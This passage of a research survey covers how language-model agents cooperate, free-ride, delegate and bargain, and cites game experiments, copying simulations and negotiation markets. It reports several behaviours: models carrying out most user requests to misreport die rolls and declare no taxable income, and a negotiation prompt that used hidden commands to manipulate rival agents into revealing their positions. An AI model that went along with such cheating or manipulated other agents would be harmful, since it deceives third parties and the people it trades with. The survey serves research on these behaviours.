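The drop in cooperation in the first two rows is very large, but OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o differ in training as well as in whether they reason. Anthropic's model can run with or without reasoning, and its cooperation fell only six points with reasoning on, so reasoning does not necessarily cause a large drop.

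Selfish models can also make the others less cooperative. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them how long the game would last. In groups with two GPT-4o players and two o1 players, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%, and the group ended below 50%. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

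*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a game in which players could reward or punish one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy had 20 tokens of play money per round. Each round, players first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. People in a similar earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7, and the other three models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting.

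o3-mini's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 tokens on the low setting to 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high, which doesn't fit a simple link between more reasoning and more selfishness. The trend is weak, though, because the high setting had only one run and almost 30% of its contributions were five tokens or less.

When explaining their choices, models whose cooperation collapsed cited the Nash equilibrium and the benefits of free-riding much more often than the cooperative models, which wrote about raising the group's earnings. To enforce cooperation, people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A model that rarely punishes may have trouble with a persistent free-rider, though each group in this experiment consisted of copies of one model.

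#### Reasoning over a long history

Thinking ahead ought to favour cooperation in a repeated game. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the Traveller's Dilemma and a game about trust. Two or three copies of a model played up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance after each round that another would follow. By the formula in the last section, that chance makes cooperation an equilibrium in most such games. The prompt included instructions to aim for long-term reward and to reason step by step.

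The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. With no history, the models tended to defect. Two rounds of history were enough to make most of them cooperate, but longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see the last two rounds, and in 20.6% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more whatever the length of the history.

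Liu and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation to past defections that remain in a long record. One stray defection leads to retaliation, and the models keep reacting to both long after a player with a shorter memory would have stopped. When the researchers replaced the history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered. Removing the step-by-step reasoning also often reduced the decline.

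Reasoning reduced cooperation because of what the models reasoned about. The researchers fine-tuned one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, including the three not in the examples. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned partly just to cooperate.

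Greater capability has no consistent effect on cooperation. In GovSim, more capable models did better because even a selfish agent gains from preserving the lake's fish, if it can plan far enough ahead. Li and Shirado's game had only one round, so cooperating could bring no later benefit, and most reasoning models kept their money. In Affonso's newer results, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, and Anthropic's larger models cooperated more than its small ones. These gaps may partly reflect different opponents, but they do not support the idea that the strongest models are the most selfish.

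### What game experiments can show

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognise it and repeat what it has read about how to play. Neutral labels such as "Option J" make this less likely, but the payoffs are still familiar. Li and Shirado avoided telling models that a game would repeat, because the models had probably read that cooperation works well in repeated games. Fontana and colleagues tested whether their models understood the game by quizzing them on the rules and the score. The models mostly answered correctly, but a model that understands the rules may still be using a memorised strategy.

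Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect behaviour as much as the incentives do. In Huynh and colleagues' game, the standard prompt contained two hints at an equal split. Removing them raised Qwen3-235B's average contribution from 18.4 units to 34.7. A different rewording, which kept the rules and the hints, lowered Grok 4.20's average from 35.1 to 20.6. The other three models' contributions hardly changed in either case. The language of the prompt can also affect cooperation. In one set of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese.

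Four of the studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, and its results show how far a measured disposition depends on the experiment.

| Study | Conditions | How much Llama 3.3 70B cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Copies of itself, with rewards and punishments available | It contributed 94% of its money |
| Liu and colleagues | Copies of itself, told to aim for long-term reward | Consistently high in several games |
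| Backmann and colleagues | Programs that always cooperate or always defect | 20%, or 49% with a moral story |
| Affonso | Ten rounds, with various opponents | 14% after the opponent cooperated, 22% after it defected |

The first two studies alone would suggest that this model is reliably cooperative. The conditions differ in so many ways that it is unclear which difference matters most, but copies of a cooperative model tend to keep one another cooperating. A single cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence about a model without a description of its partners and prompt. Large differences between models under the same conditions are better evidence.

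Models can also match people as a group while behaving differently as individuals. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated a large experiment in which 625 people on a grid each played the prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. With Llama 4 in every position, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had with people. Average cooperation was fairly close, at 29% for the model and 37% for people. But individual people varied more than twice as much around their average as individual instances of Llama 4 did, and they responded differently to their neighbours' behaviour. Llama 4 was also the closest match among nine models, so some of the group-level similarity comes from picking the best match.

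When AI agents act on their own, how similar they are to each other can matter more than how similar they are to people. In Huynh and colleagues' game, almost every copy of Qwen3-235B contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. Groups of these copies reached the target in only 2% of games. Every group that failed would have succeeded if each player had repeated its previous move. A group of people would probably have included a few who kept contributing.

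Most of these experiments put copies of one model together, but agents with different owners will often run on different models. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players reached the target every time. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, only 11 of 30 groups did, because the other five contributed exactly their share. Groups of six Claude Haiku 4.5 players tended to contribute slightly more than they needed to, and they usually still reached the target when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them.

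## Selfish instructions from owners and how they spread

An owner can often override a model's disposition with a sentence in the prompt, as happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Huynh and colleagues' game. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result by Phelps and Russell (2025), who prompted models to be cooperative, altruistic, competitive or selfish. The models' gifts to another player and their cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas changed accordingly.

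According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Imas and colleagues (2025) found that results still varied substantially between owners when they delegated tasks to a model. But harsher instructions don't always earn more. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which agents bargained on behalf of people, aggressive instructions made no significant difference.

### Why an owner might want an aggressive agent

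Economists worked on this question decades ago, with human managers as the agents. John Vickers showed in 1985 that a firm can earn more if its manager pursues something other than profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd worked out which goals competing owners would choose for their managers. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make. Each unit sells for its cost plus 30, minus the total number of units on the market. If each firm makes 10 units, the profit on a unit is 10 and each firm earns 100. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. For example, a firm that made an eleventh unit would lower the profit per unit to 9 and earn 99.

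Now one owner tells its agent to value sales as well as profit. The agent acts as if its costs were lower than they are, so it makes more. The rival's agent, which still maximises profit, knows this and cuts its own output, since an extra unit earns less when the other agent makes more. With the best instruction of this kind, the first owner's agent makes 15 units and the rival's makes 7.5. The first owner earns 112.5 and the rival earns 56.25.

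The first owner could not get this result just by announcing that it will make 15 units. Once the rival had settled on 7.5, the first owner's most profitable output would be 11.25, so the rival would have no reason to believe the announcement. An agent that really values sales will not cut back, which makes the threat credible.

But the other owner can do the same. If each owner chooses the best instruction given the other's choice, each agent makes 12 units and each owner earns 72. An owner who went back to a profit-maximising agent would earn only 64, so both keep their aggressive agents even though both were better off without them.

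| Agents | Units made | Profit per unit | Owners' profits | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 | 200 |
| One is aggressive | 15 and 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 | 253 |
| Both are aggressive | 12 and 12 | 6 | 72 and 72 | 288 |

The customers' gain is the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay. When both agents are aggressive, the owners lose 56 between them and the customers gain 88, so total welfare rises. The owners are in a social dilemma with each other, but customers benefit when they fail to escape it.

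An aggressive agent gives its owner an advantage only if the rival knows the agent is aggressive. If the rival's agent did not know this and kept making 10 units, the aggressive agent would make 13.75 and its owner would earn only about 86, less than with an ordinary agent. Owners of AI agents normally keep their prompts private, which weakens the case for aggression. Fershtman and Judd expect managers who deal with one another repeatedly to learn each other's incentives, and they note that an owner can also hire someone already known for an aggressive temperament. The equivalent for AI agents would be choosing a model with a reputation for hard dealing.

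The effect also shrinks as the number of competitors grows. With two firms, each agent acts as if a unit cost 6 less than it really does. This falls to about 2.7 with ten firms and 0.3 with a hundred, according to Fershtman and Judd's formula.

If firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices, the effect reverses. An owner then gains from an agent that keeps its price high, because the rival's agent responds by raising its own. Both owners earn more, and customers pay higher prices. The gentler agent is worse for the public in this case, so it is hard to tell from the tone of an instruction whom it will harm.

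Fershtman and Judd also sketch a case in which the agents bargain with each other. An owner can gain by ensuring that its own agent loses less if talks break down, because the agent can then hold out for more. Telling a language model that it doesn't matter whether the deal goes through might work the same way.

In the public goods game, selfish instructions pay whether or not the others know about them, and there are no customers to benefit.

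### Whether people ask machines to cheat

Many people would be uncomfortable explicitly ordering an agent to act dishonestly for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegating to a machine makes dishonesty easier. They showed 597 Americans ten die rolls on a screen and paid them according to the numbers reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it. Among those who used the program, the share who were honest depended heavily on how they instructed it.

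| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures for those who did. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that the dial lets people benefit from a lie without spelling it out. This result is worrying because owners mostly give AI agents goals and leave the method open. Someone who would never write "lie to the seller about my budget" may happily write "get me the lowest price you can".

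The 15% figure probably overstates the problem a little, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, and some people may have picked a middle setting without thinking of it as a lie. But changing the labels on the dial made little difference.

When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from human agents, but the machines were much more likely to obey. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents refused most such requests, even though refusing lost them money.

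The die rolls have no obvious victim, so Köbis and colleagues ran another version with a tax. People earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The models complied less often than in the die-roll task, but they still carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across the two tasks. In the tax task, people also asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

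Warnings in the prompt reduced cheating, but mostly when they were explicit. A reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity made GPT-4 refuse most die-roll requests. The three other models usually kept cheating unless the researchers ended the user's message with a ban on misreporting die rolls. An owner who wants to cheat will not add such a ban, and a developer cannot write one for every task in advance.

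All four models are now old, so these obedience rates may not hold for current ones. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents for ten rolls. The comparison between ways of giving instructions should stay accurate for longer, because it measures people rather than models.

Owners can also get dishonesty without asking for it, by choosing an agent with a record of dishonesty. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed people how different agents had reported past die rolls, then let them choose among those agents. People preferred the dishonest ones, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

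### What happens when owners copy success

Selection pressure is the tendency of agents or instructions that earn more to be kept and copied. An owner can add to it without wanting to harm anyone, just by noticing that someone else's assistant is getting better results and asking how they set it up.

Willis and colleagues simulated this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to design strategies for the three games described earlier: the public goods game, the game in which a disaster strikes unless half the players contribute, and the game about a shared stock such as a forest. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using that word or "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial". The other half asked for a "Selfish" one, using that word or "individualistic", "opportunistic" or "self-interested".

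The model first described its strategy in words and then turned the description into a Python program. The researchers generated 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. The programs cost almost nothing to run, so the researchers could put hundreds of agents together. A developer could also read such a program before releasing it.

The instructions had a large effect on how often the programs cooperated. Willis and colleagues ran every program against every possible history of a seven-round game with four players. In the public goods game, Claude's Collective programs cooperated 68% of the time and its Selfish ones 8%, compared with 67% and 9% for GPT and 39% and 14% for Gemini. Wording also had an odd effect in the forest game, where strategies written for the word "collective" were closer to the Selfish ones than to the other Collective ones for all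 three models.

A typical Selfish program by GPT in the public goods game keeps its money in the first round. It contributes only after at least half of the others have done so for two rounds in a row, and it stops permanently if fewer than half contribute in two consecutive rounds. This is a sensible way to avoid being exploited, but if every player runs this program, nobody ever contributes. Groups of GPT's Selfish programs ended up close to the worst possible outcome. Gemini's Selfish programs were more likely to start by cooperating, and groups of them did fairly well.

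#### The copying rule

The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, their agents play at least four games in random groups of either 4 or 64, with 20 rounds in each game. Each user i then looks at one other user j, chosen at random, and copies j's model and attitude with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))).

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the least a single agent could earn and 1 is the most. β sets how much users care about the difference between their payoffs. In the main experiment β is 1, so a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and a user with a payoff of 0 copies one with a payoff of 1 only 73% of the time.

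The bias towards copying higher-scoring agents is weak. In a public goods game with 64 players, an agent that always free-rides outscores a contributor in the same group by about a third of the payoff scale. The contributor would copy the free-rider with a probability of 58%, compared with 42% the other way round. But the simulation runs for 2,000 generations, so a slight bias has time to add up.

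In every generation, each user also has a 0.25% chance of switching to a random model and a 0.25% chance of switching to a random attitude. These random switches favour neither attitude, so if payoffs made no difference, about half of the users would be Collective on average.

#### The results

Willis and colleagues ran each version 100 times and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. They measured welfare on a scale from the players' worst possible total (0%) to their best (100%).

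| | Public goods | Disaster | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In the public goods game, a score of 4% means that a player gets about 1.04 per round on average, when everyone could have had 2. In the disaster game, the large groups' 23% is no better than if nobody had tried to prevent the disaster. If all 64 players free-ride, the score is still about 24%, because the worst total comes when the group falls just one contribution short and all the other contributions are wasted.

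Copying changed both which models people used and how they instructed them. In groups of 64, 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the disaster game ended up with a Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini. In the public goods game, this combination also did worst when everyone used it, so a developer that looked only at which of its models users preferred would be misled.

Large groups can do poorly even without selfish instructions. When all 64 players in the forest game ran Gemini's Collective programs, they reached only about 50% of the scale.

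#### Why small groups do better

Willis and colleagues attribute the results of the public goods and forest games to group selection. Suppose half of all users are Collective. A Collective user in a group of four has a one in eight chance that the other three are Collective too. Such a group earns a lot, so other users copy its members. In a group of 64, the chance that all the others are Collective is practically zero, so Collective users almost always have free-riders to support.

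Luck in the draw is probably not the whole explanation. Its effect should shrink when agents play more games before copying each other, because good and bad groups average out. Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, and the results hardly changed. Welfare in groups of four was 63%, 57% and 90%.

Another likely reason is that one agent has more influence in a small group. In a group of four, each agent makes up a third of what any other agent sees, so its choice to contribute or stop may lead the others to do the same. One agent among 64 has almost no such effect. An agent also loses less by contributing in the small group, because its share of the fund is larger.

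In the forest game, outcomes depended heavily on the choice of model. Gemini's programs preserved the stock in groups of four whatever their instructions, and 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with Selfish instructions. When the researchers raised β to 4, so that users copied success much more reliably, the Collective share fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose slightly to 94%. Nearly everyone was now running a Selfish Gemini agent that harvested with restraint. A selfish instruction does no harm if restraint serves the agent's own interest and the model is good at recognising this.

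Stronger copying reduced welfare in the public goods game, from 65% to 49% in groups of four and from 4% to 1% in groups of 64. Higher stakes can have the same effect, because the copying formula multiplies the payoff gap by β. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) used a similar rule to model competition between strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, and found that always defecting was more common at the largest payoffs than at the smallest in all 80 settings tried.

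### Why two-player games give a better result

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write "aggressive", "cooperative" and "neutral" strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing.

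With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points per round against one another, while its aggressive strategies averaged only 2.09 against the cooperative ones. The cooperative strategies mostly copied the other player's last move, so trying to exploit them soon led to mutual defection. The aggressive strategies still outscored their cooperative opponents, which averaged 1.55, but both would have scored higher by cooperating.

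The researchers then simulated populations of 12 players. At each step, a copy of one player replaced another player chosen at random, and players with more points were more likely to be copied. Each run continued until only one attitude was left. Starting from equal numbers of each attitude, aggression would win a third of the time by luck alone. With GPT-4o, it won in 13% to 19% of runs, depending on the style of the prompt.

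Some results were worrying. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggression won more often with GPT-4o, in 16% to 28% of runs. Willis and colleagues suggest that these accidents help an aggressive player because its partner can't be sure a defection was deliberate. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy also made the aggressive strategies more profitable without making the others worse. When two thirds of the players started out aggressive, GPT-4o's populations became entirely aggressive in 35% to 66% of runs without accidents.

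The most obvious difference between the two experiments is that players in one had only one partner, so they knew whom to punish. The experiments also used different models, copying rules and instructions. An agent told to be "selfish" has a reason to cooperate when that earns more, while an agent told to be "aggressive" may pick fights that it loses. The encouraging results from 2025 may be partly explained by aggression being a poor way to make money.

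Newer models are unlikely to be the reason for the worse results in 2026. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated the two-player experiment with newer models and still found that cooperative strategies had the advantage in populations of 12. It does not show whether the copying rule or the scale explains the conflict with the large-group results. The 2026 experiment with large groups provides some evidence for scale, because its groups of four and 64 used the same models and copying rule, but only the large groups collapsed.

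Selection can also push different models in opposite directions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a repeated game of donations for ten generations. The half that earned more survived each generation and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend among those built on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that some of this came from how each model rewrites advice rather than from selection. Willis and colleagues' 2026 simulation avoids that problem, because users copy the instruction itself and the random switches favour neither side.

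### How far the simulation resembles real owners

The players in the 2026 games are anonymous, much like users who share an online service. But the company that runs the service can see every account and slow down heavy users. The result applies best where nobody can monitor and limit use this way, or where whoever can has no reason to do so.

The agents also can't talk to one another. Talking might help, but most models in Piatti and colleagues' fishing game ruined the lake despite their monthly discussions. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) goes further and lets agents propose rules for the group, vote on them and choose whom to punish. Whether the agents arrive at rules that help the group depends partly on the model and the prompt.

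All three models were small and used little reasoning effort, to save money. Larger models might well do better in the forest game, where a selfish agent can gain from thinking ahead. It is much less clear that they would in a public goods game with 64 players, because if one player's contribution doesn't influence the others, a cleverer selfish agent will free-ride at least as consistently as a less clever one. But the programs can't change once a game begins, so the simulation leaves out agents that notice things going wrong and propose something different.

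Every user in the simulation asks for either a Collective or a Selfish strategy, but many real owners would ask for neither. In the 2025 experiment, strategies written under neutral instructions behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. If that were true of current models, the decline could start only once some owners began asking for selfishness. It may not be true of all of them, since some of the models Affonso tested rarely cooperated even without being told to be selfish.

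Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that users know how well others are doing. In the simulation, users learn a peer's model, attitude and approximate payoff. A person whose assistant is slow to answer usually doesn't know that a neighbour's is faster, let alone that the neighbour told it to ignore everyone else. Companies can judge this better, since they measure costs and revenue and hire from one another. A vendor that compares results across thousands of customers could spread a profitable instruction faster than word of mouth by making it the default.

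Willis and colleagues also leave out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any preference unrelated to payoffs. They tested weaker copying by lowering β to 0.25, so that even the least successful user copies the most successful one only 56% of the time. Groups of 64 still reached only 19%, 26% and 24% of the scale in the three games. That test doesn't cover users who refuse on principle to run a selfish agent. Such users would keep the Collective share above some minimum, but the minimum might need to be high to protect welfare. In the public goods game, welfare among Claude's and GPT's programs had already dropped sharply when about 40% of the group was still Collective.

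The simulation's generations have no fixed length in real time, and Willis and colleagues present it as showing where copying leads rather than as a forecast. 2,000 generations would take 167 years if owners reconsidered their instructions once a month, but about five and a half years if software rewrote the instructions every night and kept whatever earned the most.

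## Bargaining between stronger and weaker agents

An owner can give its agent selfish instructions, but it can also try to gain an advantage by paying for a stronger model. Researchers have measured this advantage mainly in bargaining, where two sides decide whether to make a deal and how to split the gain from it.

Suppose a seller will sell a bicycle for anything above 30 dollars, and a buyer will pay up to 70. At a price of 50, each gains 20. At 60, the seller gains 30 and the buyer gains 10. Every price between 30 and 70 produces the same total gain of 40, so better haggling only moves money between the buyer and the seller. But if the talks fail, the bicycle stays with the seller, who values it less, and neither gains anything.

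Talks can fail even between competent agents, because neither knows the other's limit. Suppose the seller's agent can make one final offer, will accept no less than 30, and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 40 or 70. If it asks for 39, the buyer will accept either way and the seller gains 9. If it asks for 69, the buyer will accept only half the time, but the seller's average gain is 19.5. The agent therefore asks for 69. If the buyer's limit is 40, its agent refuses, and the two sides miss a deal worth 10 in total. The buyer's agent can't prevent this by stating its limit, because an agent with a limit of 70 would also say 40.

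In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no complete solution. If both limits are private and it is uncertain whether any price would suit both sides, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy. The proof assumes perfectly rational parties, so more intelligent agents would not solve the problem. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, surveys trading from floor traders to AI agents and concludes that impossibility results like this one still hold, though new technology changes the size of the resulting losses.

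### Project Deal

The best evidence on unequal agents comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), because it involved real people and belongings and assigned the models at random. In December 2025, Claude models bought and sold things for 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office, who each had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's chat system for a week without consulting their owners.

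Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but the participants didn't find out which market was real until the end. In that market, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and their owners then met to exchange the goods.

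| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

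The average price was about $20, so the two price effects are each worth 12% to 13% of a typical sale. In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus acted for the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Haggling may not explain all of the difference. Anthropic points out that the figures may overstate the effect on prices if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

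The additional deals matter more for welfare than the prices, because each worthwhile deal creates a gain. But Haiku's users may have lost out on some of these deals, since only one agent can buy a given bicycle.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance.

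This is worrying because people who don't notice a loss have no reason to complain or change agents. However, a fairness rating is a poor way to detect such losses. In the bicycle example, a price of 45 or 55 would leave both owners better off, and most people would probably call either one fair.

Instructions made less difference than the model. Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to negotiate hard. Aggressive sellers got roughly $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because their asking prices were about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sellers' prices. Aggressive sellers were also not significantly more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. With 69 participants, though, the experiment could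 have missed a modest effect.

The participants were also volunteers from one AI company who traded cheap items with colleagues, using money their employer had given them. A car dealer's agent would face a stranger and have much more to gain from each sale. Both models are now out of date, and the experiment can't show how large the gap would be between models from different developers.

### What good instructions can do

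In a much larger experiment, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) found that instructions can matter a great deal. They had 253 people from more than 50 countries write prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was about the price of a chair. The other two, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a job candidate, had several terms to settle.

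When agents bargain over several terms, they can increase the total gain as well as divide it. If a tenant cares most about the rent and a landlord cares most about the length of the lease, a long lease at a lower rent may suit both better than a compromise on each term.

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt for dominance and for warmth, meaning how far the prompt told the agent to be friendly and understanding. Warm agents reached deals more often but got less out of each one. In the scenarios with several terms, they still earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations failed. Dominant agents took a larger share of the value in their deals, but those deals created less value in total.

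The most successful prompt overall had the agent plan at length before negotiating, by setting a walk-away price and working out what the other side probably wanted. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for total value created and the 93rd for value claimed for itself, so its owner did well without much harm to the others. The prompt that claimed the most value for itself used hidden commands to manipulate other agents into revealing their positions. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

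Entrants in the competition had five days to refine their final prompts, while Project Deal's participants gave brief instructions in an interview. This could explain much of the difference between the two results. A strong model may also plan without being told to, in which case a good prompt would add less.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices traded books through agents. Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did, which supports the earlier finding about models.

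### When winning the negotiation loses money

An agent that always holds out for a better price may lose more from failed talks than it gains from the deals it makes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its own budget, and the seller's had an estimate of the wholesale cost. OpenAI's o3 was the best haggler in both roles, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 made the most total profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, because it got good prices and completed a high share of its sales.

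The researchers measured how much money owners lose by using a weak agent. They compared deals between a strong and a weak agent with deals in which both agents were strong. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. Weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly describe sales of expensive property and may not apply to cheaper items such as laptops.

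A seller that loses 14% of the price also loses a larger share of its profit. If a shop pays 80 for an item and normally sells it for 100, an agent that accepts 86 cuts the profit from 20 to 6.

Some agents made deals they should have refused. Qwen2.5-7B went over its owner's budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%. In the bicycle example, a buyer whose agent pays 80 is 10 worse off than if the talks had failed. Other agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the negotiation reached its limit of 30 rounds.

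A generous budget also led to smaller discounts. This is partly because a buyer with a low budget can afford the item only at a large discount. But some agents with high budgets revealed them when the seller asked, and then accepted prices above the retail price. An owner can avoid this by setting the agent's budget below what the owner can afford, at the risk of losing some good deals.

### Finding the right deal

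An agent can bargain well and still get little for its owner if it bargains with the wrong business. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues tested this in a simulated market where agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. When customers' agents were given the three most suitable businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best total gain for customers. Customers gained noticeably less when the agents had to search for businesses themselves.

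When the researchers raised the number of search results in a market of Mexican restaurants from 3 to 100, the customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few restaurants, and often not the best ones.

The agents also usually accepted the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they hardly ever chose the third. A business with a fast agent could therefore beat one with better food or lower prices. Bansal and colleagues warn that this would encourage businesses to spend money on speed instead of on what they sell. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at waiting for other offers.

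Anthropic concluded that the market in Project Swap was limited more by what agents didn't know about their own owners than by how they traded. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent correctly predicted 61% of the time which of two books the owner would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that wrongly thinks its owner would pay at most 25 for the bicycle will turn down a price of 50, however well it negotiates.

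### Unequal access to good agents

If we measure welfare only by the total gain in dollars, it makes no difference whether the bicycle sells for 45 or 55. But it matters if the same people lose every time, especially if they are poor and need the money more. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) expect differences in who has an agent, how good it is, and how many agents an owner can run at once. Large companies have an advantage in all three. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using an automated system in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts because there were too many for its staff to handle one by one.

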